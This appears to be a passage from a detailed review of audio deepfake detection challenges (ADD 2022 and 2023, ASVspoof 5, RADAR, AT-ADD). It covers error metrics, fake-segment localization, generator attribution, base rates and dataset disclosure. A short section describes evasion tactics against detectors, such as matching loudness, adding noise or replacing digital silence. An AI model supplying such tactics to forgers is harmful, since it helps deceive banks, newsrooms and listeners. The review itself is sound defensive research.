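The 4.8% in 2022 and the 60.66% in 2023 are on different scales. The first is an error rate calculated over whole clips, while the second is an F1 score calculated over seconds of audio, where higher is better. A system can recognize a manipulated clip and still lose F1 by marking the wrong word or misplacing the edges of the faked part.

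The closest 2023 counterpart to the 4.8% EER is the winner's sentence accuracy of 82.23%, meaning it misjudged about 18% of clips. The comparison is loose because the EER assumes a threshold chosen using the correct labels, while teams in 2023 had to commit to a verdict on each clip. The 2023 test also had different recordings and a new kind of edit. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the second test was harder, even though teams now had more than 25,000 partial fakes to train on.

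### Later work on location

By 2025 the best published F1 on the ADD 2023 location data had risen from 60.66% to 73.97%. He and colleagues attribute the higher score to PET, a method that compares high-frequency content across frames and marks the frames that don't fit. Another method, AGO, reached 71.87% by training a network to rely less on features peculiar to one source of recordings. Both methods detect mismatches within a recording, so they don't need to classify a stretch as synthetic. This suits data in which some of the false words are real speech, but it may work less well on recordings that last for hours, where the speaker's surroundings can change without any tampering.

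The F1 figures are only roughly comparable, because the systems make decisions at different intervals, from 10 to 40 milliseconds. The survey lists an overall challenge score of 82.54% for AGO, which can't be right under the challenge's formula, because with an F1 of 71.87%, even perfect sentence accuracy would give only 80.31%.

Progress looks much faster on datasets where all the replacements are synthetic. On PartialSpoof, an English dataset from 2021, the segment-level EER fell from 16.21% to 3.58% by 2024. One system has reached 0.08% on Half-Truth. The ADD 2023 data are clearly harder, and a system that does well on the older datasets may have learned to recognize a few generators and splicing methods.

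Newer competitions have moved to video. In the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge, held in 2024 and again in 2025, entrants must find the start and end of each manipulation in video clips with sound. Its first dataset has about 860,000 partial fakes, made from transcripts that ChatGPT rewrote with deletions, insertions and replacements. The best system in the survey has an average precision of 94.75% when a predicted stretch need only overlap the true one by half, but 50.66% when the overlap must be 95%. The looser standard may not be enough for an investigator who wants to know which word is false.

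Work from 2026 has made the audio task harder again. The dataset in *Toward Fine-Grained Speech Inpainting Forensics* has 496,989 fakes in six languages, with up to three separately replaced words in a clip. Even with three replaced words, only about 6.5% of a clip is fake. A language model chooses words that change the meaning, and a voice-cloning system speaks them. Blending the edges and matching the volume then removes some of the clues a boundary detector relies on.

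### Recognizing the generator

The other new task of 2023 was to name the source of a fake. The training set had 3,200 clips from each of seven classes: genuine speech, three commercial services (Aliyun, DataBaker and Aispeech) and three vocoders (HiFi-GAN, WaveNet and World). The labels for fakes mix complete systems with single components, since a vocoder is only one part of a commercial service's system.

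The test had 79,490 clips from new speakers. About 13% came from the one unfamiliar generator, Baidu's text-to-speech service, and systems had to label those clips "unknown". Each class appeared in clean, noisy and compressed versions. The organizers compressed clips with a video tool to imitate what happens to audio on social media.

They also scored this task with an F1, this time counting clips. For each of the seven known classes, they calculated precision (the share of clips with that label that belonged to the class) and recall (the share of the class's clips that were labeled correctly). They averaged each measure across the seven classes, then combined the two averages with the same F1 formula as in the location task.

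Neither average includes the unknown class. Yi and colleagues point out that the unknown clips still affect the score, because a Baidu clip labelled "Aliyun" lowers the precision for Aliyun. But the score doesn't measure what share of the unknown clips a system found. A system that never used the "unknown" label would still get an F1 of about 93% on this test if it named every known clip correctly and spread the Baidu clips evenly over the seven known classes.

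The top three teams had F1 scores of 89.63%, 83.12% and 75.41%. The two baselines, which used the same ResNet but different ways of spotting unknown clips, scored 53.50% and 54.16%. Nine of the 11 teams beat both baselines.

The winners, Lu, Zhang and colleagues, also came second in detection in the 2023 game. Their paper, *Detecting Unknown Speech Spoofing Algorithms with Nearest Neighbors*, starts from the observation that different vocoders leave traces in different frequency bands. They first trained networks to sort clips into the seven known classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every clip to one of its classes, and it may do so with high confidence even when the clip belongs to none of them.

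The team therefore added a distance check. A trained network represents each clip as a long list of numbers, and clips from the same generator should have similar lists. The method uses the angle between lists to measure how far a test clip is from each training clip in a class, then takes the distance to the 200th nearest. If that distance is small, the clip probably belongs to the class. If it exceeds a threshold, the method labels the clip "unknown". Using the 200th neighbour instead of the nearest makes the result less sensitive to a few odd training clips. The team set the threshold from distances within the training data, so it needed no examples of the unknown generator.

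The check improved all five of the team's models. The best one went from 77.13% to 85.78%, and the smallest gain was from 75.85% to 79.09%. Because nothing else changed, these gains are better evidence than the final score that the method recognized unfamiliar speech. A weighted combination of the five models produced the winning 89.63%. The best single model used a spectrogram and did slightly better than the team's two models that used wav2vec 2.0 features. Noise again made a large difference. Adding it to the training clips had raised one model's F1 from 64.89% to 76.75% before the team added the distance check.

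The test included only one unknown generator, so it is hard to say how well the method would handle others. A new system built around a familiar vocoder could be close to a known class. Nearest neighbours have still remained useful for naming generators. In 2025 Stan, Combei and colleagues applied them directly to the features of a self-supervised speech model, with no further training, and reported an F1 of 93% across five other collections of deepfakes.

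## What the results measured and how later research used them

### When fakes are rare

In round one of the 2023 game, 29% of the test clips were fake. The share would probably be much smaller among recordings sent to a bank or newsroom, and then most of a detector's warnings can be wrong even if its equal error rate (EER) is fairly low.

The winning detector in the 2022 noise task had an EER of 21.7%. If 10 of 1,000 clips were fake, the detector would flag about 8 of the fakes at the threshold that gives this EER, along with 21.7% of the 990 genuine clips, or about 215. Fewer than 4% of these 223 warnings would be correct.

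More generally, if a share *p* of the clips is fake and the EER is *e*, the share of warnings that are correct is

$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}$$

When a detector runs at its EER threshold, half of its warnings are correct if its EER equals the share of clips that are fake. If 1% of clips are fake, the detector therefore needs an EER of 1% or lower for at least half of its warnings to be correct. The winner of the 2023 game had an EER of 11.56% in round one. About 76% of its warnings would be correct on that test, but only about 7% would be correct in a collection where 1% of the clips are fake.

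Users can choose a threshold other than the one used for the EER. A bank could flag only the most suspicious clips and accept that more fakes will get through. But the bank can't work out how many more from the EER, which describes a single point in the trade-off between missed fakes and false alarms. Two detectors with the same EER can perform very differently at a stricter threshold.

### Newer detectors on the ADD tests

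*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 openly available detectors and three commercial ones on 14 test sets, four of them from the ADD challenges. The table shows the lowest EERs on those four, next to the original winners' scores.

| ADD test | Original winner | Best commercial detector, 2025 | Best open detector, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 noise task | 21.7% | 11.94% | 31.04% |
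| 2022 game | 8.6% and 11.1% (two rounds) | 2.31% | 15.74% |
| 2023 game, round one | 11.56% | 2.62% | 19.37% |
| 2023 game, round two | 13.05% | 5.01% | 18.44% |

The open detectors scored worse than the systems of 2022 and 2023, but they had much less suitable training data. Eleven of the 12 were trained on clean English speech from ASVspoof 2019, and the other on part of ASVspoof 2021. The original entrants had Mandarin training data and, in the noise task, some noisy adaptation clips. Without those clips, Vicomtech's winning system had an EER of 32.20%, close to the best open detector's 31.04%.

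That open detector combines wav2vec 2.0 with the AASIST classifier, the same pairing used by the winning system in the 2023 game. Its EER on ASVspoof 2019 was 0.22%.

The commercial results are harder to interpret because Dowerah and colleagues don't report what data the companies used to train the systems they submitted. The ADD organizers offer the 2023 data for download, so a company could have trained on some of the test recordings. There is no evidence that any company did, and leaked ADD data alone could not explain the lead of the best commercial detector, Whispeak, which also did well on the other test sets. Its EER averaged 3.05% over all 14 test sets, compared with 13.84% for the best open detector. Dowerah and colleagues plan to release test sets without labels to reduce the risk of leakage.

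Whispeak's 11.94% on the 2022 noise task was its worst result on any of the 14 sets. The task was more than three years old by then, and its fakes came from older generators, so the noise and music probably still caused much of the difficulty.

Another commercial detector, from Resemble AI, had EERs of 21.07% and 28.27% on the two rounds of 2023. Dowerah and colleagues suggest that it struggles with partly manipulated speech, but that can't explain much of the error, because only 1,333 of the 33,376 fakes in each round came from a speech editor. Missing all of them would account for only 4 percentage points of the detector's miss rate.

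The leaderboard also gives some idea of how detectors would do with a fixed threshold. An ordinary EER uses a separate threshold for each test set, so Dowerah and colleagues also pooled the scores from all the sets and found a single threshold for each detector. Whispeak's error rate barely changed, but the rate for Syntra, another commercial detector, rose from an average of 5.76% over the separate sets to 11.29%. Pooling also gives larger sets more weight, so the single threshold may not explain the whole difference.

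Room echo can raise error rates even more. When Dowerah and colleagues added simulated reverberation to LibriSeVoc, an English dataset, the best open detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 1.96% to 21.39%.

### What a detector may have learned

A detector can achieve a low error rate without having learned to recognize synthetic speech. King reports that M. Li and colleagues found flaws in the ADD 2022 data, including a considerable difference in intensity, roughly loudness, between the genuine and fake clips. A classifier could rely on this difference alone, and a forger could then defeat it by changing the volume.

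One ADD 2022 entry, by Deng and colleagues, looked for simple defects such as stretches of digital silence or empty frequency bands. Some generators do leave these defects, but they are easy to remove. King describes an attack in which Hua and colleagues added noise to the fakes or replaced digital silence with recorded room sound. Both methods were highly effective against a detector that relied on silence.

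Genuine recordings can also contain misleading traces of processing. Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues (2025), in *AUDDT*, give the example of a video call, where software removes background noise before compressing the speech. A sensitive detector might mistake these traces for signs of a fake. Their toolkit runs a detector on 31 datasets and reports results by category, so users can find such weaknesses.

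Zhu and colleagues also classify genuine speech that has only passed through a vocoder as "vocoded real", because neither the words nor the voice has changed. The 2023 winners had labelled such audio as fake in training. King points out, however, that internet calls may legitimately use neural codecs, which compress speech and regenerate it with a neural network. A detector trained to reject every regenerated waveform might reject those calls too.

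### Disclosure and access to the data

In *Open Challenges in Synthetic Speech Detection*, Cuccovillo, Papastergiopoulos and colleagues (2022) reviewed the available datasets and objected that the organizers of the 2022 ADD challenge had not revealed which generators they used. As a result, researchers could not study how a particular vocoder or voice-conversion method affected detection. They also had to request the data from its creators, could use it only for non-commercial purposes and could not redistribute it, even in altered form. Cuccovillo and colleagues concluded that the data had "low usability for systematic research".

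Keeping the generators secret during a contest is useful because teams that know them can prepare for them. Cuccovillo and colleagues accepted this argument for ASVspoof, though they also criticized ASVspoof for secrecy about its generators. The argument doesn't justify keeping the generators secret after the contest.

For the 2023 challenge, Yi and colleagues answered much of this criticism in their 2024 article by naming the sources of the fakes, giving the number of clips from each and providing a download address. But about 60% of the fakes in the game's test came from commercial services, an earlier synthesis contest or rival teams, and for most of these the article identifies the source but not the components of the system.

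The 2022 generators remain less well documented. In *AT-ADD*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare the datasets of ten challenge tracks but give no number of generators for the 2022 noise task, because the official description doesn't report one. They count 22 for the 2023 game, which is the number of sources in the organizers' list. That list counts all the rival teams as one source and all the entrants in the synthesis contest as another. Judging by the number of clips, those two sources represent about 12 and 16 systems, which would bring the total to nearly 50.

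Cuccovillo and colleagues also objected to the genuine speech in the 2022 data, which came from one corpus, recorded with the same equipment and unbalanced in gender, age and accent. Publishing a list of generators doesn't address this problem. The 2023 test drew on more varied recordings, but the training set for the audio fake game still used that corpus alone.

### The reporting of the 2022 entries

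King complains that the summary paper on ADD 2022 says little about the teams' systems, and could find papers for only a few detection entries and one generation entry. This makes it hard to work out why some teams did well. Reporting improved in 2023. King estimates that about half of that year's roughly 50 entries had a published paper, and the organizers' 2024 article also compares the features, classifiers and training methods of the top five teams in each task.

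Only three teams beat the best baseline in the 2022 noise task, and King makes the more serious claim that at least one of them came from the organizers. King cites *Audio Deepfake Detection Based on a Combination of F0 Information* (Xue, Tao and colleagues, 2022). Two of the organizers, Jianhua Tao and Jiangyan Yi, are among its authors, but that doesn't establish that the paper describes one of the three entries. King discusses only the paper's use of voice pitch to detect fakes.

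In the published results, Vicomtech came first and the team from Chung-Ang University and Korea University came third, so an entry from the organizers could only have been second. The claim may be right, but it is unconfirmed.

### Limits the organizers concede

Yi and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 article that detectors still generalize poorly, and that even the leading ADD systems perform much worse on audio from unfamiliar generators or recording conditions. The leaderboard results a year later are consistent with this.

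The organizers are fairly critical of their own fake game. They think it had too little interaction between attackers and defenders, because teams did little more than generate clips and have them judged. They would like a contest in which the two sides respond to each other in real time. The 2023 game had only two rounds, so each side had one chance to adapt.

Yi and colleagues also suggest that detectors should be fast enough for live calls, work in several languages and help users understand why a clip seems fake. They want comparisons with human listeners and evaluation measures that reflect real conditions, but they don't propose a replacement for the EER.

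### Later challenges

Three later challenges addressed some of these problems. ASVspoof 5 continued the older English-language series in 2024, and AT-ADD and RADAR followed in 2026. Xie and colleagues compiled the table's counts, which include training and test data.

| Challenge data | Languages | Generators | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADD 2022, noise task | 1 | not reported | 165,607 |
| ADD 2023, game (detection) | 1 | 22 | 175,601 |
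| ASVspoof 5, detection | 1 | 32 | 1,004,081 |
| RADAR 2026 | 4 | 15 | 146,760 |
| AT-ADD 2026, speech | 96 | 47 | 245,655 |

AT-ADD, short for All-Type Audio Deepfake Detection, is not a third ADD challenge despite the similar name. Its organizers come mainly from the Communication University of China and Ant Group, and they cite the ADD series as earlier work. Ruibo Fu of CASIA co-wrote the two ADD challenge papers and the AT-ADD papers.

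The challenges had different rules on training data. ASVspoof 5 had an open condition that allowed outside data and models. King reports that this reduced error rates dramatically and that team T45 did best. He also reports that most entries improved on the top systems of 2021. The ASVspoof 5 test was still difficult for detectors from outside the challenge. In the 2025 leaderboard, the best commercial system had an EER of 9.92% on it and the best open one 14.40%.

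RADAR also allowed outside data, as long as it didn't overlap with the development set. AT-ADD stayed closer to ADD's use of a common training set. Teams could use general-purpose speech models and add noise or echo, but could not train on other deepfake collections. This restriction makes methods easier to compare, though a company building a detector would have no reason to follow it.

RADAR focused on how recordings are altered before anyone checks them. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 102,726 clips in English, Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese, including regional varieties of English and Mandarin. The organizers put both genuine and fake clips through random combinations of compression, echo, music, sound effects and simulated dropouts. This extends the idea of the 2022 noise task to the kinds of processing audio undergoes online.

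The best equal error rate (EER) was 5.10%, compared with 42.6% for the baseline, a wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST model trained on ASVspoof 2019. The baseline appears to be the same published model that had an EER of 0.22% on ASVspoof 2019 and 31.04% on the ADD noise task.

The RADAR organizers also made it harder to tune a system to the final test by allowing one submission a day for eight days, far fewer than in ADD 2022. The team that led on the development data had an EER of 1.27% there but 5.67% in the final, where it came second. Luong and colleagues caution that their processing is simulated, and that severe processing may give genuine speech the same kinds of artefacts as fake speech.

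AT-ADD had one track for speech and another in which a clip could be speech, singing, music or environmental sound. As in the 2023 location task, teams had to label every clip genuine or fake, so they chose their own thresholds. The score, Macro-F1, averages the F1 for genuine clips and the F1 for fakes. In the second track, the organizers also averaged over the four types of audio. The winners scored 90.71% on speech and 96.10% in the mixed track, against 76.73% and 79.47% for the best baselines.

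Xie and colleagues then examined where the top five speech systems failed. On average, the systems caught only 72.84% of the fakes from the BigVGAN vocoder and 83.18% of those in one set that had been played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded. They caught nearly all the fakes from most other generators.

The errors on genuine speech were worse. The five systems correctly accepted between 16.71% and 79.99% of the genuine clips in one collection, recorded with a range of devices, so even the best system rejected a fifth of them. About 86% of the speech test was fake, which made false alarms much less noticeable than they would be where fakes are rare.

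The AT-ADD organizers released the data with labels for each generator, which meets the main objection to ADD 2022. But neither AT-ADD nor RADAR kept the fake game. Their organizers chose the fakes, so no entrants were trying to defeat the detectors.
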